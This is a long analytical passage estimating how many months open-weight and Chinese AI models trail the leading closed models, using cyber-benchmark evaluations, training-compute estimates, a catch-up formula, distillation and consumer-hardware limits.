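Even with equal token budgets, the models' costs differ widely. By AISI's estimate, a full run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One run with Opus 4.5 therefore costs as much as about 70 with V4 Pro. At equal cost, the lag would probably be shorter on tasks where extra attempts help, but it might hardly change on the network, where a model may stall at the same step every time. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight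 models, so its tests probably underestimate them slightly.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a modified version of its general index that uses only cyber benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model on the index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

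Epoch AI built the June 2026 version from results that others had published, including those from AISI's short tasks and simulated networks, capture-the-flag exercises run by OpenAI, public leaderboards, and two simple benchmarks run by Lyptus. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about, and only one, from Microsoft, deals purely with defence.

Most of the benchmarks measure the success rate of a single attempt, but one of OpenAI's gives the model 16 attempts. This difference matters little as long as every model gets the same number of attempts on the same benchmark, because the index then treats that benchmark as easier. Epoch AI also adjusted for tasks that nobody can solve. For example, it assumed that only 65% of the flaws in the ExploitGym benchmark can lead to full success, and rescaled the scores to match. Any assumption of 50% or more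 gave similar results.

A greater difficulty in estimating the open-weight lag is that closed developers own several of the benchmarks and mainly publish results for their own models. An open-weight model's position on the index is therefore likely to depend on fewer tests, and its score is probably less certain.

Even for closed models, the index measures gaps in months only approximately. Epoch AI found that the version of Mythos Preview released to selected partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Part of this uncertainty comes from the trend line, which is not needed to compare two models, but the one-month range for GLM-5.3 is still not the full margin of error.

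The date from which the six to seven months are counted also matters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, when only selected security partners had access. Six to seven months before that, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had just come out or were about to. But AISI and CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 to be at that level in June, and GLM-5.3 is clearly stronger. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks in a private Anthropic benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of them.

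The results agree better if Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is counted back from mid-October, when it was published, to around the release of Mythos Preview. The estimate would then include the two months since GLM-5.3 was announced, so the lag at that announcement would be four to five months, close to AISI's result for short tasks.

### Where the estimates agree

| Tester | Open-weight model | Type of test | Lag in months |
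|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network | just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | simulated network | at least 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | four benchmarks | about 4, from the release dates |
| Lyptus | GLM-5 | 291 tasks of known length | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

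All the estimates fall between four and seven months, except V4 Pro's result on the network. This range is narrower than the one for general capability, even though the testers used four different methods and four different open-weight models.

The estimates share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Cyber ECI uses results from both AISI and Lyptus. CAISI's cyber rating, the Lyptus study and the Cyber ECI all include Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and CVE-Bench, a set of flawed web applications. If open-weight developers have trained their models for these well-known tests, all three will underestimate the lag. AISI's and CAISI's comparisons are the closest to independent confirmation.

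The estimates do not settle whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber than overall. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four in cyber. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimated a general lag of four months in early 2026 and a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Those two figures cover different models and periods, and the general one counts near-ties as matches. Without near-ties, the general lag was six months, close to the cyber figure.

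The lag in cyber may also depend on the developer, because a company that concentrates on cyber can shorten its lag there without catching up in other domains. Cyber was among V4 Pro's weakest domains in CAISI's May evaluation. By August, Chinese companies were tuning their open-weight models specifically for cyber tasks, according to Axios.

Nearly all these figures measure how well models exploit known flaws or solve exercises that call for similar skills. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for it that the best models hadn't already saturated. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The lag in finding flaws could therefore be shorter than the lag in exploiting them, but recognising a flaw in code someone has already picked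 out is easier than searching a whole program for it.

### Why the lag is longer on long tasks

AISI found longer lags on the simulated network than on short tasks for both open-weight models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a related pattern. GLM-5.2 did better on short technical tasks than on multi-stage attack scenarios or open-ended research on real software.

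Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security, closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 was announced eight months later, but this is only a rough indication of the lag because Irregular did not say that the two models scored the same.

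One possible explanation is that small differences in the success rate per step compound over a long task. If a model completes each step with probability p and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability p³². A model that succeeds on 93% of steps would finish about one run in ten, as Kimi K3 did, while one that succeeds on 98.5% would finish about six in ten, as one of the leading closed models did.

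This explains why the score gap is large on long tasks, but not why the lag is longer. An older closed model that succeeded on 93% of steps would also finish one run in ten. If a single ability determined the results on both kinds of test, GLM-5.2 would match the same closed model on both, and its lag on the network would also be four months. A longer lag on the network implies that open-weight models are weaker at something that only long tasks require.

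The weakness could be in planning, keeping track of earlier results or recovering from mistakes. Developers can create and train on large numbers of short tasks with automatic checks, whereas long tasks take more work to build and more computing power to run. Companies behind the leaders may therefore have concentrated on short tasks. Distillation could have a similar effect if it passes on short solutions better than long plans.

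The other possibility is that GLM-5.2 lacks a particular cyber skill. The steps on the network come in a fixed order, so a model that cannot do one of them gets no credit for any later step it could have done. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which fits a single obstacle and a model losing track of its plan equally well. AISI could test which explanation is right by starting GLM-5.2 at step 12, with the earlier steps already complete. If the model then made good progress, step 11 was probably the obstacle. If it stalled again after another ten or so steps, the length of the task would be the more likely cause.

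Chance may also contribute, at least for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks apart, and GLM-5.2's lag is either seven months or four depending on which of them it matched in ten runs. V4 Pro's results are harder to explain by chance, because it matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the older Sonnet 4.5 on the network, and AISI's other networks gave broadly similar results. In 2025, AISI also found a lag twice as long on METR's tasks as on general benchmarks, so the pattern is not confined to cyber.

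In Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, the size of the lag depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, 84.5% to 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But it trailed on ExploitBench, 54.4% to 78.0%, and on ExploitGym, where it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. CyberGym only requires a model to make a program crash, while the other two give credit for going much further. Epoch AI also considers CyberGym essentially saturated, so a lead of less than one point there means very little.

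### Biology and chemistry

No comparable estimate of the lag in months appears to exist for dangerous capabilities in biology or chemistry. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

CAISI included sensitive biological questions in its assessment of GLM-5.2, but it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did and fewer than other Chinese models did. A model with weaker safeguards can answer more questions while knowing less, so these results can't be used to estimate a lag in capability.

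General science tests do not show how much a model would help someone carry out laboratory work, because they ask for answers to written questions. On GPQA Diamond, which includes biology and chemistry, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. The differences are within the margin of error. On FrontierScience, which also covers physics, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%. Measuring help with laboratory work would require trials with people and equipment, which are slower and more expensive than running a model on a simulated network. To express the difference in months, researchers would also have to repeat the trials with several open-weight and closed models of known dates.

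## The lag in training compute and hardware

All the lags described so far come from test scores. Researchers can also compare models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can't raise this figure by training on test questions. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, it was almost three years behind the closed frontier in training compute but about six months behind by ECI score.

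### How researchers estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can use a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active ones.

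DeepSeek-V2, for example, has 21 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI therefore estimates its training compute at 6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The other method estimates training compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies it to RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure model that academics trained for four weeks (2.4 million seconds) on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. If each chip can perform about 30 trillion operations a second and training uses 30% of that capacity, the total is about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

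Leading closed developers seldom publish the inputs to either calculation, so the figures for their models are much less certain. Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. It estimated 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1 by assuming that OpenAI built the model from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the extra training. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, it guessed the number of parameters to reach an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

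Both methods cover the training of the finished model and leave out the experiments that came before it. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, including smaller companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Developing a model therefore takes much more compute than training the finished version.

### A compute lag of almost three years

To find a compute lag, researchers look for the date when a closed model first used as much training compute as a given open-weight model. These figures come from Epoch AI's May 2026 table:

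| Model | Kind | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | open-weight | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
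| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-4 used 3.6 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 and came out 34 months earlier. Kimi K2.5's compute lag is therefore at least 34 months, and longer if a closed model before GPT-4 had passed Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In 2024, the compute lag and the capability lag were about the same. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the formula above is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model used more training compute than GPT-4 and came out 16 months later. The lag in matching GPT-4 on MMLU was also 16 months. Reporting on Epoch AI's study that November, TIME wrote that compute had historically been a good proxy for capability, but that open models could sometimes do as well with less.

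That exception has since become typical. Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a sixth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B and scores far higher. Llama 3.1-405B also took slightly more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger closed model released seven months later.

The three-year lag applies to Kimi K2.5, not to open-weight models as a group. A compute frontier, like a score frontier, is the highest value reached so far, so the open-weight frontier is still at least as high as the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. The leading open-weight developers of 2025 chose, or could only afford, much smaller training runs than Meta's. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between open and closed models has grown, though not dramatically. It warns that the models trained with the most compute are often not the best, and thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

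### The catch-up formula

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability because they find better training methods and data. A model can therefore trail the best closed models by years in training compute but only by months in capability.

Suppose a closed model reaches some level of capability with C FLOP, and the compute needed for that level then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs only C / gᵗ. A follower that has C / R can match the closed model once gᵗ = R, which gives

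t = ln R / ln g

A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute (R = 4) would need two years to match the leader's current model if the compute required halved each year (g = 2), and one year if it fell to a quarter each year (g = 4).

GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's figures. The predicted lag then depends on g:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | Predicted lag |
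|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 months |
| 6-fold | 16 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5, sooner than any of these values of g would predict. A lag of 5.7 months would require g to be about 170.

Part of the mismatch comes from the choice of closed model. Kimi K2.5 had not quite caught up with GPT-5, scoring 1.8 points lower. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, closing that gap would take about a month and a half, which would bring the lag to just over seven months. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, is between o3 and GPT-5 in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. If it scored at least as high as Kimi K2.5, the lag was 7.6 months. With that lag and the same compute ratio, the required g falls from 170 to about 47.

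The formula also helps explain why the leading companies' greater resources have not lengthened the lag, even though Nathan Lambert of Interconnects expected them to. The lag depends on the logarithm of R. If the leader and the follower both triple their compute, the difference in compute triples but the lag stays the same. If R doubles, the lag grows by only 4.6 months at g = 6.

### Why no single rate fits

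One can solve the formula for g using any closed model and a later open-weight model with a similar score. The table shows the g each pair would require.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | R | Months between releases | Required g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2 | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 | 3 | about 4,000 |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86 | 7 | about 3,200 |
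| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 11 | 6 | about 170 |

The formula's estimate that methods improved 4,000-fold in a year is too high. It assumes that the leader and the follower would be equally efficient if they trained on the same day, which is often untrue. If xAI needed far more compute for Grok 4 than OpenAI or DeepSeek would have needed for the same score, Kimi K2.5 had most of its advantage from the start, and the formula wrongly counts that advantage as seven months of progress.

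Short intervals make the error worse. An eightfold difference in efficiency between two companies is plausible, but if their models come out three months apart, the formula converts it to an annual rate of 4,096-fold (8⁴). The GPT-4 pair is less sensitive because it covers 14 months. It gives the lowest rate, and it also relies on a near-tie.

Reasoning models break another assumption, that efficiency improves smoothly. Once OpenAI showed with o1 that such models worked, other developers could get most of the gain in one step. According to Epoch AI, several did so within months, sometimes with several times less compute than OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses for o1.

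### How wrong could the compute figures be?

A lower compute figure for GPT-5 would bring the prediction closer to the observed lag. For a lag of 5.7 months at g = 6, R would have to be 2.3 instead of 11, so GPT-5 would have used 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4. For the longer lag of 7.6 months, R would have to be 3.1, and GPT-5 would still have used slightly less than GPT-4. OpenAI could have gained capability from better methods alone, but Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's compute would have to be almost four times too high.

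The estimate for Kimi K2.5 could also be too low. The usual formula covers only the main training run, but developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Epoch AI gives the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 the same estimate as the original, 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the figure barely reflects the further training that separates the two. However, reinforcement learning compute is also missing or uncertain for closed models, and counting it on both sides could raise or lower R.

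Errors in the figures are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pair with the best-supported figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-0528, gives the most extreme result. Epoch AI marks those figures as "likely" and "confident".

If benchmark scores overstate the follower's ability, the observed lag would be too short. On private benchmarks, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind in May 2026. If Kimi K2.5's lag had been that long, the required g would be between 19 and 38, far below 170 but still well above 6. Unless g is that high, Moonshot AI must have had some help that OpenAI did not have when it trained GPT-5.

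### Copying published methods

Followers can learn a lot from what others publish, and even from the news that something is possible. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months while knowing only the outline of its design. Their model, RoseTTAFold, used about half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

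Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. The leaders can copy too, most easily from open-weight developers, who publish the most. OpenAI, for example, can use DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning. Leading companies also pay researchers more, and most of the large advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. Some of those advances save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a follower with less compute gains less from copying them than the leader did.

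These are good reasons to think that followers will not draw level, but they matter less for the length of the lag. To match GPT-5 six months late, Moonshot AI needed better methods than OpenAI had when it trained GPT-5, but they did not have to be better than OpenAI's methods in January 2026. A follower can get such methods by copying, even if OpenAI also benefits from every innovation. The formula already includes this kind of progress in g.

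Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it would have to train a new model, which might take three months. The lag can be shorter only if the follower started or heard of the method earlier. DeepSeek, for example, had known of o1-preview for four months when it released R1.

### What distillation adds

Distillation helps a follower more than it helps the leader, because only the follower has a better model to learn from. Strictly, distillation means training a smaller model on the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders normally get only finished text from a closed model, so they train their own model on its answers to a large number of questions.

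DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, some 4 billion tokens in total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
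| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the formula for training compute, roughly one five-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for R1. The comparison leaves out the much larger amount of compute Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5, but a follower that already has a decent model needs only the small extra amount.

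For that amount, distillation raised the 32B model's score on GPQA Diamond from 47%, for Alibaba's own version, to 62% in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had reached 47% in February 2024, and o1-mini had reached 62% in September 2024. Distillation thus reduced the model's lag on this benchmark from nearly eleven months to a little over four.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation from R1 saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundred times on MATH. The MATH result is probably weak evidence of general capability, because even the smallest student model scored 84% on it while doing badly on the other two tests.

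Epoch AI gives two examples as evidence on broader capability. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

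GPT-5 mini looks better in those votes than on benchmarks. Its ECI is 145.6, more than four points below GPT-5's, and o3, released almost four months earlier, scored higher. OpenAI has full access to its own models, including all their output probabilities, and still lost about four months of progress when it made GPT-5 several times smaller. An outside developer with access only to the models' text would probably lose more.

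Epoch AI's tentative conclusion is that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap several times over but does not close it. The catch-up formula can include such an advantage. If distillation gives the follower E times as much capability-relevant compute as it really has, the lag becomes

t = ln (R / E) / ln g

For GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, this gives the following lags in months:

| Advantage from distillation (E) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
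|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 16 | 7 |
| 3-fold | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| 5-fold | 9 | 6 | 2 |

A sixfold yearly improvement (g) combined with a three- to fivefold advantage from distillation (E) gives a lag of six to nine months. This range includes the observed lag, whether measured from GPT-5 or o3-pro, and most of the range on private benchmarks. A 60-fold yearly improvement with no distillation fits about as well, so distillation's contribution cannot be determined from the lag alone. An estimate of g based on how quickly followers catch up already includes the benefit of distillation, so applying E as well would count it twice.

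### Did Moonshot AI distil Claude?

Whether the Chinese developers had this advantage is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would make 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

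Independent evidence is weaker. Some analysts compare how often models use particular words and phrases, and their results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, since it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models contain data from DeepSeek's models.

In July 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's weak cyber results support the accusation. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks. A distilled model could then do well on general tests and poorly on exploits, as Kimi K3 did.

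But Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot AI had put less effort into cyber training. GLM-5.2 did even worse on the same exploits. A better test would compare Kimi K3 across several equally difficult fields, only some of which Anthropic's filters block. If the model were weak in all the blocked fields and strong in the others, distillation would be a much more likely explanation.

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot AI had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips. Extra chips would help a company run more experiments and generate more training data, but they would not change a compute estimate based on a model's size and training tokens.

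Distillation has limits. Capability falls as the student model gets smaller, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Students may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Followers also still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task.

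### Models that fit on a home computer

Most people cannot run the best open-weight models at home, even though the weights are free. In August 2025, Epoch AI therefore looked at open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It estimated that the best of them matched closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The card's memory limits model size because it has to hold the model's weights, a record of the text so far and supporting software. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB of usable memory (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for the software, which leaves about 21 GiB for the weights. A compressed format that stores most parameters in four bits uses about 0.54 bytes per parameter on average, so the card can hold a model of roughly 40 billion parameters. The previous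 card, the RTX 4090, could hold about 27 billion. By the same arithmetic, the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B alone would fill four RTX 5090s.

Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best consumer-sized models and another through the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between them on four tests:

| Test | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
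| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 |

Comparisons of individual models give similar results. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, a little over seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

The lag is much longer on LM Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2024, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, above GPT-4's 31%, though both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. On LM Arena, Phi 3 Medium was 74 points behind GPT-4. Phi 3 Medium has 14 billion parameters, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months.

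On LM Arena, though, the small models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while the overall frontier gained 80. Epoch AI attributes the progress of consumer-sized models to distillation, better graphics cards and training compute that has grown about as fast as that of closed models. Developers have also trained open-weight models on more data for their size. The ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. This takes more training compute but produces a more capable model for the same amount of memory.

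Limiting models to one card seems to add a few months to the open-weight lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, AISI found a lag of four months in 2025 for open models of any size, while Epoch AI found a lag of 6.3 months for those that fit on one card. The two groups used different matching rules, so the difference of about two months is a rough estimate.

Long reasoning leaves less memory for a model's parameters. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer on average, and the record of a text that long takes up about 15 GiB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for EXAONE 4.0 32B. Users can compress a model further or move part of it into the computer's ordinary memory, but this somewhat reduces speed or quality.

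Epoch AI has not updated this estimate. Its figures end with models from August 2025, before open-weight developers released any of the models that lead the rankings in 2026.

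## The lag of rival closed developers and of Chinese developers

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones, Chinese developers with American ones, and second-rank developers with the leaders gives different answers for some models and periods, although the three comparisons overlap. People often treat the first two as the same because Chinese companies have released most of the leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. The third gets mixed in as well because the second rank includes closed American developers such as xAI and Meta.

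### Where the three comparisons differ

The table uses scores from Epoch AI's index data of 1 September 2026. Each lag runs from the release of the first closed American model with at least the same score, and near-ties do not count.

| Model | Country | Weights | Release | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | open | 5 August 2025 | 140.7 | 7.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | open | 4 June 2026 | 143.1 | 14.1 |
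| Qwen3.7-Max | China | closed | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | China | open | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | US | closed | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 |

The two American open-weight models, from OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia, have the longest lags. The short open-weight lags of 2026 therefore depend on Chinese companies publishing their weights. If those companies kept their best models closed, the open-weight lag could grow by months while China's lag stayed the same.

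Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed. Its closed Qwen3.7-Max scored higher than any Chinese open-weight model until Kimi K3 came out eight weeks later. When Qwen3.7-Max was released, China was 5.2 months behind the United States, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, was 6.0 months behind the closed frontier. The difference is small, and in 2025 there was none. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored one point lower than the company's open-weight Qwen3 model from July.

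### xAI, Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba

For second-rank developers, the lag below is measured from the first OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model that scored at least as high. Google's models are compared only with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. All scores are from the September data.

| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | First leading model to reach that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
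| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | o3 | 2.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.3 |
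| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 | o1 | 16.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 20 April 2026 | 149.3 | GPT-5 | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 | 4.9 |

Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, scored higher than every model xAI and Meta had released by the end of August. Its confidence interval, 154.7 to 159.7, includes the scores of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2, so its lead over them is not certain, but it was at least roughly level with both. The open-weight lag in 2026 is therefore behind OpenAI, Anthropic and, until recently, Google.

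Google set the record with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 but did not set another in this data. The comparison for August 2026 is slightly unfair to Google, because Flash is its line of smaller, cheaper models. In July 2026, the newsletter writer scaling01 compared American and Chinese models and found Google behind the Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index. But on the ECI, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 are only 0.2 points apart.

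The French company Mistral has fallen furthest behind. Mistral Large 2 trailed by 3.5 months in July 2024, Mistral Medium 3 by 7.8 months in May 2025, and Mistral Medium 3.5 by more than 16 months.

A long wait between releases can add many months to a developer's lag, as it did for Meta. Llama 4 Maverick was 6.8 months behind in April 2025, and the data include no further Meta model until Muse Spark a year later. Meta's lag had grown to almost 19 months by the day before Muse Spark came out, and the release cut it to less than five months.

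### How much the score of Muse Spark matters

Muse Spark's lag also changes with each edition of the index.

| Edition | Muse Spark's ECI | First leading model to reach that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 155.11 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.28) | 2.0 |
| July 2026 | 154.57 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.72) | 3.9 |
| September 2026 | 152.56 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.06) | 4.6 |

The May edition of Epoch AI's index put Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, two months behind Claude Opus 4.6. Over the next two editions, Muse Spark's score fell by 2.5 points and its lag more than doubled. The September score is still within the May confidence interval of 151.5 to 163.7, so the May score was imprecise rather than wrong. New benchmark results or the index's new statistical method could have caused the change.

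Qwen 3.6 Max's lag also changed, although its score moved less. In May it had 150.16 points, just above GPT-5 and just below GPT-5 Pro, which gave it a lag of 6.4 months. Its September score of 149.33 is below GPT-5's, so its lag is now 8.4 months. A score two points higher or lower would put Grok 4.6's lag anywhere between 5.3 and 8.0 months. Differences of a month or two between the followers in the table therefore mean little, but Mistral's much longer lag is clear.

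### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI counted how often a new model took first place on the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. The longest leads since GPT-4's were o1's, at 98 days, and o1-mini's, at 96.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two explanations for the shorter leads. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large advance, and competition has since become much fiercer.

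The count of 17 exaggerates the competition because it includes every leading model, even when the developer stayed the same. The September data also contain 17 leading models after GPT-4. OpenAI replaced one of its own models in eight of the 17 changes, and the lead passed to another company in the other nine. OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of the time between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5.

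Models hold first place only briefly, mostly because releases are frequent and the improvements are small. Each new leader raised the record by about two points on average, and at 14 points a year the frontier rises two points in a little over seven weeks. The median time in first place would be the same if a single company had released all the models at that pace.

To measure the leader's margin over its nearest rival, one can instead count the days until a model from any other developer matched each leading model. On the September scores, the median for the 16 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro is 90 days, or three months. The times vary widely:

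- OpenAI matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days.
- Anthropic matched GPT-5.4 Pro after 96 days.
- Google matched GPT-5 after 103 days.
- DeepSeek matched o1-mini after 130 days, before any other American company did.
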